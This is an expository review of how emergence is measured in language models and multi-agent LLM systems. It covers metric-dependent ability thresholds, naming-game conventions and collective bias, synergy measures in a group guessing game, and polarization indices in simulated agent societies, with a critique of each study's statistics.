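Some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their performance on 12 datasets against training loss instead of model size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

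Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets using the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold but stayed at or above 0.75. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, whatever the question, scores 0.75, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement therefore came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

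This is good evidence that a metric with a cut-off did not create the threshold on those two datasets. The researchers did not repeat the check on the word problems, where answers take many steps and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest. The threshold they found is also a point where a flat curve starts to rise gradually, not a sudden jump from no ability to mastery.

Training only one model of each size can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They tested whether the models could add numbers longer than any they had trained on. At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one that could and one that mostly could not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match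 with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. As models grew, the *average* accuracy across seeds rose fairly smoothly, while the *most common* accuracy jumped. Researchers who train one model per size will therefore probably see a jump that would disappear if they averaged over many seeds, even with the same measure of accuracy.

A smooth curve on a continuous metric can also hide sudden changes when the metric is an average. For example, if a hundred skills each appear abruptly but at different times, their average rises smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the overall curve did not show.

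The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but continues. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) largely agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, and cites an experiment in which continuous metrics made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable at 0.01% of the target compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, the loss on single examples, and models' internal representations. These positions are compatible, since a benchmark average can be predictable even if individual skills appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci argue that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. In their view, the best evidence for emergence is a simple internal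 mechanism that explains the ability, and researchers have looked for one in only a few cases.

### The naming game

Studies of interacting agents also use the word emergence, usually for group-wide order that nobody imposed, though some researchers define it through information theory. A standard test is the naming game. The software repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own recent interactions, usually the last five. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so the agents have no incentive to reach group-wide agreement.

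Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with 24 agents and ten letters as names. Early pairs seldom matched, but then one letter took over. With three of the four language models tested, populations shared a convention by round 15, where a round is N interactions and N is the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, reduced the list of names to two words and varied the group size. The two papers score and check their main results as follows.

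| Result | Score | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| A shared convention emerges (Ashery and colleagues) | Share of interactions in which the names match | Four language models; up to 200 agents and 26 names; a simple mathematical model of the game |
| Some names win more often than others (Ashery and colleagues) | Share of 20 to 40 runs that end on each name | Four language models; other names and prompts |
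| A committed minority overturns a convention (Ashery and colleagues) | Matches in 95% of the last 3N interactions | Four language models; share of choices that go to the minority's name |
| Bias grows with group size (Flint and colleagues) | Share of 1,000 runs that end on each word, where a run converges once at least 98% of the last 3N interactions match | Four language models; 11 word pairs; other payoffs, memory lengths and randomness settings; time to consensus; analysis of an infinite population |

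### What counts as consensus

Suppose that each agent independently uses the majority word with probability 0.95. On average, 95% of agents will use that word, whatever the size of the group. As with the ten-token answer, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all N agents use the word at a given moment is 0.95^N, which is 29% for 24 agents and 0.6% for 100. A researcher who counts only unanimity would conclude that large groups cannot coordinate, even though individual agents behave the same way in both groups.

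Both naming-game papers use the rate at which pairs match rather than requiring unanimity at a single moment. This rate does not fall automatically as the group grows. If a share x of choices goes to one of two words, a random pair matches with probability x² + (1 − x)². In the example above, that is 90.5% whether there are 24 agents or 100. Reaching 98% requires about 99% of choices to go to the same word, so Flint and colleagues' rule is stricter than it may sound.

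However, a small group can pass their rule by luck more easily. With three agents, the last 3N interactions are only nine, and all nine must match. If three agents chose between two words by tossing coins, they would match nine times in a row within the limit of 1,000 rounds about 95% of the time, and the rule would record a consensus. With 24 agents, at least 71 of the last 72 interactions must match, which would almost never happen by coin toss. Agents in the naming game don't choose by coin toss, so most of the recorded agreement in small groups is probably real. But a comparison of consensus across group sizes should include a random baseline at each size.

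Agents in the real game don't choose independently, because they react to what they remember. In a two-name version with Llama 3.1, Ashery and colleagues found that agents repeated the name 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Agreement therefore makes further agreement more likely. Once all the agents remember only the same name, almost none depart from it, and the chance of unanimity no longer shrinks with each added agent. Nearly all the populations that Flint and colleagues simulated reached consensus, including very large ones.

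The match rate does not show why agents agree. Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that language models may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models they asked all identified the game as having two players, and that agents who locked in their first successful name would have blocked group-wide agreement. They also pointed out that recognising the game does not tell an agent which name should win. This is a good defence of the findings on bias but a weaker one of the findings on convergence, because agents that repeat a success and switch after a failure can converge whether they learned that strategy in training or inferred it from the prompt.

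### Bias with and without a memory

Both papers claim that unbiased agents can form a biased group. Ashery and colleagues tested individual bias by asking agents with an empty memory to choose between the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half, yet populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M more often than on Q. Flint and colleagues also tested agents with an empty memory, and called an agent neutral if its probabilities were within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.005 from an even split, which for two words means less than one percentage point from 50%.

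These are strict tests of an agent's first move, but agents make nearly all their moves with a memory. Ashery and colleagues report that on its third move, after two failures, the same Llama agent chose M 85% of the time if it had played M and then Q while its partners played Q and then M. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would have had the same percentage in both cases. The agent is therefore biased as an individual, and a researcher can discover this by testing it alone with invented histories.

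Whether collective bias arises "without individual bias" thus depends on how one measures individual bias. A narrower finding still holds and is useful: testing a model without any history does not predict what a group of its copies will do. For example, Flint and colleagues report that individual agents had nearly the same first-move preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama on "his". They also report that Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

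### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The smallest group of such agents that could overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name the group had to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even when no such agents were added.

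The match rate alone cannot identify such a reversal. The 2% figure comes from populations of 48, so it corresponds to a single committed agent. If the other 47 ignored it completely, only the pairs that included it, 2 in every 48, would fail to match. The match rate would then be 95.8%, already above the 95% threshold. The researchers also plotted how often agents produced the minority's name, and this measure shows that the population changed its convention. For most models, they counted only reversals within 30 rounds. A smaller minority might succeed if it had longer, so the percentages are specific to that time limit.

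### Group size and the infinite population

Simulating thousands of language-model agents directly would take a lot of computation, so Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. Their simulated agents then drew choices from these stored probabilities. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 0.60 with 3 agents, 0.72 with 10, 0.98 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. Flint and colleagues call the favoured word strong and the other weak. They report a critical population size above which every run that reaches consensus ends on the strong word. This size ranges from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

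The critical size marks the end of a gradual rise, and its exact value depends partly on the number of runs. If none of 1,000 runs ends on the weak word, the true probability of that outcome could still be as high as about 0.3%. A researcher who ran a million simulations might find a few exceptions and report a larger critical size. Similarly, a weak model can score exactly zero on a small test set even if its true success rate is slightly above zero.

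A mean-field analysis avoids this limit on resolution. It describes an infinite population by the share of agents in each memory state, of which there are 1,365 for two words and a memory of five interactions. If x_k is the share in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the second counts agents arriving. Flint and colleagues looked for fixed points, where the shares stop changing, and tested whether the population would return to each one after a small disturbance.

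For most combinations of model and words, they found that consensus was stable either on the strong word alone or on each of the two words. When both are stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Chance can push a small group towards the weak word, but it matters less as the group grows, which explains why large groups become predictable.

A threshold can only record whether a run passed it before the simulation stopped. Large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" often failed to reach consensus within 1,000 rounds, but that alone could mean they were just slow. The mean-field analysis showed that consensus is unstable on either word, so the population drifts away from agreement however long the simulation runs. The researchers also found support in the time to consensus, which in larger groups was typically longer for runs that ended on the weak word than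 for those that ended on the strong one.

The analysis assumes that all agents use the same model and that any two can meet. It also relies on the same stored probabilities as the simulations, so an error in those would affect both. In the preprint of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the stored probabilities with answers that one model generated in full. The two differed significantly in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The simulations also closely matched smaller experiments with real language-model agents in all three cases compared. The growth of bias with group size is therefore well supported for this game, although the published paper notes that agents might have different biases in more natural conversations.

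## Coordination in a group guessing game

Agents in the naming game coordinate by making the same choice, so it makes sense to count matches. In other tasks, agents have to make different choices that fit together, so the best groups would have a low match rate. Riedl (2025) studied one such task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using several measures of coordination, most of them from information theory, and which groups look coordinated depends on the measure.

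### The game

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

The project page for Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high. Agents that all follow the same strategy swing between the two indefinitely. To reach 55, five agents could guess 5 and the other five could guess 6, but they have to arrive at this split without talking.

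Riedl ran 200 groups of gpt-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to consider what others might guess and to adjust their own guess to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

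Success rate, the most direct metric of coordination, did not differ significantly between the three prompt conditions. Riedl's claim that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective rests on other measures.

### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if the variables are independent. If Y is a fair coin toss and X reveals the result, it is 1 bit.

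Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and the target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who sees only A or only B still has even odds of guessing Y, but someone who sees both knows Y for certain. The pair therefore provides 1 bit of information about Y that neither part provides alone, which is called synergy. If A and B are instead both copies of Y, each provides the full bit and the second adds nothing, which is called redundancy.

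| Target Y | I(A; Y) | I(B; Y) | I(A, B; Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A bit that A and B both copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pair (A, B), with A and B independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that A and B provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. What A provides alone is its unique part plus the redundancy, and likewise for B. What they provide together is the sum of all four parts. It follows that

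synergy = I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y) + redundancy.

This leaves three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. In the last row of the table, synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 + redundancy, so synergy and redundancy are equal, but the mutual informations do not determine whether both are 0 or both are 1. The natural reading is that A and B each provide one unique bit, and that synergy and redundancy are both 0.

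Riedl mainly used Williams and Beer's own definition of redundancy, I_min. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about that value, and then averages these minimums over all the values. As a check, Riedl used the minimum mutual information, which is the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

### The measures

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess to measure how far the guess was above or below that share. The sum of these deviations is the group's error. Riedl then sorted each variable into two bins, high and low.

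The practical criterion comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It compares how well the group's error V predicts its own next value with how well the ten agents' guesses X₁ to X₁₀ predict it one at a time:

S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1)).

Rosas and colleagues illustrate emergence with a system of bits whose parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to persist while the bits change at random. S is positive because the parity predicts its own future and no single bit predicts anything. They prove that a positive S is sufficient for emergence under any definition of redundancy, but it is not necessary, because S can also be negative in a system with emergent behaviour.

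Suppose two agents copy each other perfectly and alternate between high and low guesses. The current group error then gives 1 bit of information about the next one, predicting it with certainty. Each agent's guess also predicts the next error with certainty, so the criterion subtracts 1 bit per agent and gives 1 − 2 = −1. Ten such agents would score −9. These agents are fully coordinated, even though they will never hit a target that needs different guesses. A negative score can therefore mean either that a group has no structure or that it has a lot of redundancy.

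Emergence capacity can be calculated without a group-level signal such as the error. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Riedl calculated the synergy in the information that the two agents' current guesses give about the pair's *joint* next state, then took the median over all pairs. This measure can detect only synergy between two agents.

Two further measures use triplets. I₃ is the mutual information between three agents' current guesses and the next group error, and G₃ is the amount by which I₃ exceeds the information from the best pair among the three. A high I₃ means that the three guesses help predict the next group error, and it can be high even if the agents just move up and down together. A positive G₃ means that the third agent adds information that the best pair doesn't provide.

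The last measure uses ordinary regression to test whether agents have distinct roles. Riedl fitted three mixed models to each group's deviations. The first allows only for differences between rounds, the second adds a separate average level for each agent, and the third adds a separate trend over time for each agent. A group counts as differentiated if either of the richer models fits significantly better in a likelihood-ratio test (p < 0.05). Running two tests at this level raises the false-positive rate somewhat above 5%, but the method does not require bins.

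### Bias and shuffled baselines

Estimates of mutual information from short runs are too high on average, because they cannot fall below zero and chance coincidences in the data push them up. For two unrelated variables with two values each, the average estimate from N rounds is roughly 1/(2N ln 2) bits, or 0.07 bits for ten rounds. The practical criterion adds one estimate and subtracts ten, so this bias alone would lower the criterion by about 0.65 bits with ten rounds. In emergence capacity, the table linking a pair's current state to its next has 16 cells with two bins and 81 with three. A run of 20 rounds leaves most of the 81 cells empty.

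Riedl used two standard corrections for estimation bias. Jeffreys smoothing adds half a count to every cell, and the Miller–Madow correction subtracts an estimate of the bias. The main safeguard is a shuffled baseline, the range of values the measure takes after the data are scrambled to remove the structure of interest. Shuffled data have much the same estimation bias as the original data, so subtracting the baseline's median removes most of it.

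Comparing a score with a shuffled baseline can rule out only explanations based on features of the data that the shuffle preserves. If each row of the data is a round and each column is an agent, a row shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The group's sum stays the same in every round, but no agent keeps a consistent role. A score well above this baseline depends on which agent made which guess, not just on the group's totals.

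Riedl describes the column shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts agents' histories in time, which keeps each agent's own dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. This would rule out that agents moving independently produced the score. According to the appendix, it rearranges blocks of rounds for all agents together, which preserves the alignment within each round but changes the order of events. This would rule out only that the order didn't matter.

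The difference matters most for emergence capacity. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last choice 90% of the time. Each agent's current guess then provides 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next state, and the two guesses together provide 1.06 bits. Both of Riedl's definitions give a redundancy of 0.53 bits, so by the formula above, the synergy is also 0.53 bits. Shifting one agent's history in time would leave this score unchanged, showing that it is an artefact. Rearranging the rounds for both agents would lower the score, making the real data look synergistic by comparison.

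Riedl guards against this by removing each agent's linear trend before the analysis. In another check, the functional baseline, Riedl subtracts the behavior of a simulated group of agents that follow binary search mechanically. This check is more demanding because it removes the swings that agents produce only by reacting to the same feedback.

### Results for gpt-4.1

The table shows the main results. The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether the groups' corrected scores tend to lie above zero. Each group contributes one score, so the test treats each run as one independent observation.

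| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity | highly significant | highly significant | 0.099 |
| Emergence capacity, three bins, trend removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity, three bins, functional baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| I₃ | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | 0.026 | about zero | about zero |

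Riedl concludes that both emergence tests are positive in all three conditions. The result for the practical criterion holds with either two or three bins. It also holds under both corrections for trends when Riedl pools the conditions. It is weaker when the analysis stops at round ten, where only the theory-of-mind condition remains significant (p = 0.028).

However, Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive value of the criterion itself is sufficient for emergence, and their proof doesn't extend to the corrected score. With two bins, the criterion can never exceed 1 bit, because a variable with two values carries at most 1 bit of information. Riedl's corrected scores go up to 4.88, so the shuffled baseline for that group must have been about −3.9 or lower. A group can have a negative criterion and still get a positive corrected score if its shuffled data scored even lower. The results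 therefore show that the order of rounds matters, but they don't establish emergence under every definition of redundancy.

The theory-of-mind condition has the weakest evidence for emergence capacity. When each group was tested separately, results were significant at the 5% level in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups. All three figures are well above 5%, but the Wilcoxon test for the theory-of-mind condition is not significant at that level (p = 0.099). The project page nevertheless describes the results of both emergence tests as significantly elevated in that condition.

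With three bins, whether a given prompt appears to produce emergence depends on the correction used. When linear trends are removed, the plain and persona groups pass the test and the theory-of-mind groups do not. Under the functional baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups pass. Riedl argues that the functional baseline isolates real coordination, and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure in the other test to sparse data. This may be right, but sparse data affect both tests, so a reader who trusted the linear-trend correction could dismiss the functional-baseline result on the same grounds.

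Changing the redundancy measure made less difference. With the minimum mutual information and the Miller–Madow correction, 22%, 26% and 12.4% of groups in the three conditions were significant, in the same order as before. Riedl calls this check conservative because the measure tends to overestimate redundancy. But the formula for synergy adds redundancy, so overestimating it makes synergy larger. The two measures also produce the same error for agents who ignore each other. Some of the agreement between the measures comes from their shared method, as it did when Campbell and Fiske's classmates rated four different traits.

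The conditions differ most clearly in I₃, which is near zero for plain and persona groups and strongly positive for theory-of-mind groups. G₃ is about zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so the best pair of agents predicts the group's next error about as well as the triplet does. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the shared feedback and reaching a state that is stable but "informationally redundant". The theory-of-mind prompt made groups more predictable and probably more redundant, but there is little sign that it made them more synergistic.

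The theory-of-mind condition also had the most groups with differentiated agents, meaning that some consistently guessed higher or lower than others, as the game requires. The persona condition had the second most. But success rates were no higher, so the differences were either the wrong kind or too small to help.

Riedl also tested directly whether synergy helps groups succeed. A game ends when the group hits the target, so failing groups have more time to develop patterns. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). A test of whether the third prompt raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). These results suggest that groups need both alignment and complementary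 roles, but one interaction at p = 0.014 is modest support, given how many measures and corrections were available.

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table lists the conditions in which each emergence test was significant at the 5% level, with gpt-4.1 for comparison. The last column uses Fisher's method to combine the separate tests of all groups.

| Model | Success: plain, persona, theory of mind | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion | Practical criterion, Fisher p |
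|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | no significant difference | plain, persona | all three | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | persona | plain | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | persona | all three | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | plain, theory of mind | persona, theory of mind | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | all three | persona, theory of mind | 0.00024 |

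Every model shows some evidence of emergence, but the two tests don't detect it in the same set of conditions for any model. The theory-of-mind prompt produced the highest success rate only for Llama 70B, while personas alone did better for Gemini and Qwen3. Qwen3 agents tended to get stuck reasoning about what the others were doing, so Riedl added a line to their prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

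Differentiation is a poor predictor of success, because agents can differ consistently without complementing each other. In the plain condition, 86% of Llama 8B groups had differentiated agents, compared with 64% of Gemini groups, but the Llama groups solved the task 11% of the time and the Gemini groups 60%.

### A combined p-value that doesn't fit

For the practical criterion, 21 of 600 individual gpt-4.1 groups (about 3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. Yet Fisher's method gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and within each condition.

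Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all groups. If there is no effect and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total for 600 groups averages 1,200. A combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650. With p-values calculated in the usual way, the 21 significant groups can't account for the difference. Riedl used 200 shuffles per group, so the smallest possible p-value, counting the real data as one of the arrangements, is 1/201. Even if all 21 groups had that value and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be 1,198, which is no evidence of an effect.

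One possible explanation is that many groups had fairly low p-values that fell short of significance. The appendix offers some support, since more than three quarters of groups scored above the median of their shuffled data before Riedl removed any trends. A short game may also be unable to reach significance. If the shuffle moves blocks of two rounds, a six-round game has only three blocks and six possible arrangements, so its p-value can hardly go below 1/6. But for the combined p-value to be below 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition of 200 groups, the typical p-value (the geometric mean) would have to be about 0.18, which is very low for tests with so few significant results.

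P-values of zero could also explain the combined result. A group's p-value is zero if none of the 200 shuffles scores as high as the real data and the software divides 0 by 200. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, one such group makes the combined p-value zero regardless of the other groups. *permApprox* (2026), which presents a method for approximating small p-values in permutation tests, treats zeros as a general problem with such tests. The appendix does not give the formula for the p-values, but chance alone would produce a zero in about 1 of 201 groups, or about six of the roughly 1,200 groups of the other four models. None of those models' combined p-values for the practical criterion is zero, which suggests that the software avoids the problem, at least in those analyses.

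The Llama 8B results are another reason for caution. Almost the same share of groups was significant (3.3%), but the combined p-value was 1.000. Without any effect, a combined p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value this close to 1 is unusual. It means that many groups scored *below* their shuffled data, as they would if their agents swung up and down together. Riedl reports that the agents in most Llama 8B groups did swing together.

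The combined test therefore deserves little weight. Even if every p-value is correct, it rejects only the hypothesis that no group differs from its shuffled baseline, and it doesn't show that a typical group is synergistic. The Wilcoxon tests are better evidence because they test groups in general, and they are enough to support the conclusion that the order of rounds matters. A histogram of the 600 p-values would show how the combined result arose.

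### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers need a common definition of emergence. They point out that "synergy" can mean an interaction between parts of a neural network, the advantage of a team over independent agents, or the gain from pairing a person with an AI system. Without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare such claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They contrast this kind of emergence with the emergent abilities of single models, and write that their criterion "does not hinge on how performance is scored".

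The distinction between synergy and redundancy is useful because a measure of only a group's predictability would treat the two agents who copy each other like a team with complementary roles. Riedl and Rosas regard the decomposition partly as a vocabulary for stating what simpler measures capture, and they do not want to replace those measures.

The main objection to the decomposition is that it has no single agreed definition. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed many properties that a measure of redundancy should have, and proved that no measure can have all of them. For example, with three or more sources, no measure can satisfy a few basic axioms while also keeping every part nonnegative and giving independent sources zero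 redundancy about their joint state.

Emergence capacity depends on this last requirement because its target is the joint next state of two agents. Liardi and colleagues explain that critics rejected I_min soon after its publication because it finds 1 bit of redundancy in two independent bits when the target is the pair. The minimum mutual information has the same problem. Some researchers defend a non-zero value because, if the four possible pairs are relabelled A, B, C and D, one cannot tell from the statistics that half of each label came from one source and half from the other. That position is reasonable for information in general, but a study of whether agents coordinate needs a measure that is zero when agents ignore each other.

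Riedl and Rosas concede that no definition is universally preferable and that the choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure limits any claim. They recommend choosing a definition to suit the problem and adding a second redundancy measure from a different family that could give a different result. They also advise researchers to test their software on small systems with known answers, including one in which each source has only unique information. By these standards, the guessing-game study still lacks an important check. Riedl could recompute emergence capacity from the existing logs with a redundancy measure that equals zero for independent agents, because each calculation involves only two agents and the conflict between axioms arises only with three or more sources.

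## Polarization measured as spread and as separation

A measure of how far a society has separated into camps, like a measure of coordination, needs a meaningful zero. It should be zero when agents pick their contacts without regard to opinion. One widely used index is not zero in that case, and a large study of polarization among AI agents relies on it for part of its main finding.

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of small online societies to learn how the mix of personalities in a group affects its polarization and accuracy. The main finding is that societies with more varied personalities hold more dispersed opinions but are less segregated, so whether they count as more polarized depends on the measure.

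### The TraitMix design

Bin Tareaf calls the design TraitMix. Almost every society has 100 agents, and each agent's prompt describes its level of each Big Five personality trait (Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism). The software draws these levels from a bell curve between 0 and 1. An experiment changes either the average level of a trait or the standard deviation, which sets how much the agents differ.

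Over 30 rounds, agents read a feed that favours posts by agents with similar opinions. They can post, reply, like, follow or unfollow. Every five rounds, each agent privately rates its agreement with statements on contested topics, from −3 to +3. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B and two topics, gun control and immigration. Bin Tareaf repeated the main conditions with six topics, and parts of the study with five other models.

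### The measures

Let xᵢ be agent i's opinion, x̄ the average opinion and N the number of agents. Three of the measures describe how opinions are spread:

- Opinion variance is (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².
- Extremity is (1/N) Σ |xᵢ|, the average distance from neutral.
- Bimodality is meant to detect two peaks. Bin Tareaf reports Sarle's coefficient, which is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis and has a maximum of 1.

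The other three describe separation:

- Assortativity is the correlation between the opinions at the two ends of a tie.
- Echo-chamber closure is (e_int − e_ext) / (e_int + e_ext), where e_int counts ties between agents on the same side of neutral and e_ext counts ties between agents on opposite sides. It is the E–I index from network research with its sign reversed.
- The cross-cutting rate is the share of replies that pass between agents on opposite sides.

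The table applies these to four invented societies of 100 agents, assuming that replies follow ties.

| Society | Variance | Extremity | Sarle | Assortativity | Closure | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at +2 | 0 | 2 | undefined | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| 50 at +1, 50 at −1, random ties | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 at +1, 50 at −1, ties only within camps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
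| 98 at +1, 2 at −1, random ties | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | about 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The unanimous society scores as more polarized than the evenly divided one with random ties on extremity, closure and cross-cutting replies, but as less polarized on variance. Closure also gives the same score to a society in full agreement and to one split into two camps with no contact. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by pairing a measure of like-minded ties with one of how evenly the two opinions divide the population. It counts a society as maximally polarized only if it is both evenly divided and fully sorted.

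### Varied and uniform societies

The next table shows the six-topic results for Llama 3.1 8B as differences from a baseline society. The varied and uniform societies have the same average personality as the baseline, but the standard deviation of each trait is 0.25 in the varied society and 0.05 in the uniform one, compared with 0.15 in the baseline. The human-calibrated society follows the averages and spreads of 320,128 volunteers who took a personality questionnaire.

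| Society | Variance | Extremity | Closure | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (actual values) | 1.19 | 1.36 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Varied | +0.53 | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Uniform | −0.83 | −0.08 | +0.42 | −0.13 |
| Human-calibrated | −0.89 | +0.43 | +0.50 | −0.14 |
| High Agreeableness | −0.53 | +0.17 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| High Neuroticism | +0.66 | +0.14 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

Variance and closure move in opposite directions in every row. Agreeable agents appear to reduce polarization when it is measured as variance, but to increase it when it is measured as closure or extremity.

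The uniform society is not moderate. Its extremity is about 1.28 and its variance about 0.36, so the average opinion must typically lie more than one point from neutral. Bin Tareaf calls such societies consensual echo chambers.

In the original two-topic runs, the uniform society differed significantly from the baseline on all four measures. The differences were large relative to their variation between matched runs, at 3.3 standard deviations for variance, 4.0 for cross-cutting and 1.9 for closure. The varied society differed significantly from the baseline only in variance, so the claim that varied societies are less segregated rests mainly on comparing them with uniform ones.

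The effect on variance also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B, where variance was 0.41 below the baseline in uniform societies and 0.11 above it in varied ones. But closure in that model was 0.08 in uniform societies and −0.02 in varied ones, a much smaller gap than in Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B, the third model in this experiment, variance was 0.07 below the baseline in uniform societies and 0.27 below it in varied ones, so the effect did not appear.

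### Closure and chance

Suppose a share s of all pairs of agents are on opposite sides. If ties are random, the same share of ties will cross the divide, and closure will be 1 − 2s. When a society becomes more one-sided, s falls and closure rises, even if nobody changes whom they follow.

Bin Tareaf's supplement gives s for extra runs of five two-topic conditions, so closure can be compared with this chance value. The last column divides the share of replies that crossed the divide by s, so a value of 1 would mean that agents reply without regard to opinion.

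| Society | Opposing pairs (s) | Closure if ties are random | Closure in the main runs | Cross-cutting replies relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Varied | 35% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Uniform | 15% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| High Agreeableness | 22% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| High Neuroticism | 26% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Closure is within about 0.05 of its chance value in all five conditions. The differences in closure show that some societies are more evenly divided than others, but give no sign that agents tend to be connected to like-minded agents. Assortativity gives no sign of this either, averaging −0.02 across the Llama runs and changing by no more than 0.024 in any condition. It may have correctly detected that the follower network was not sorted by opinion, although Bin Tareaf lists it as a measure that failed.

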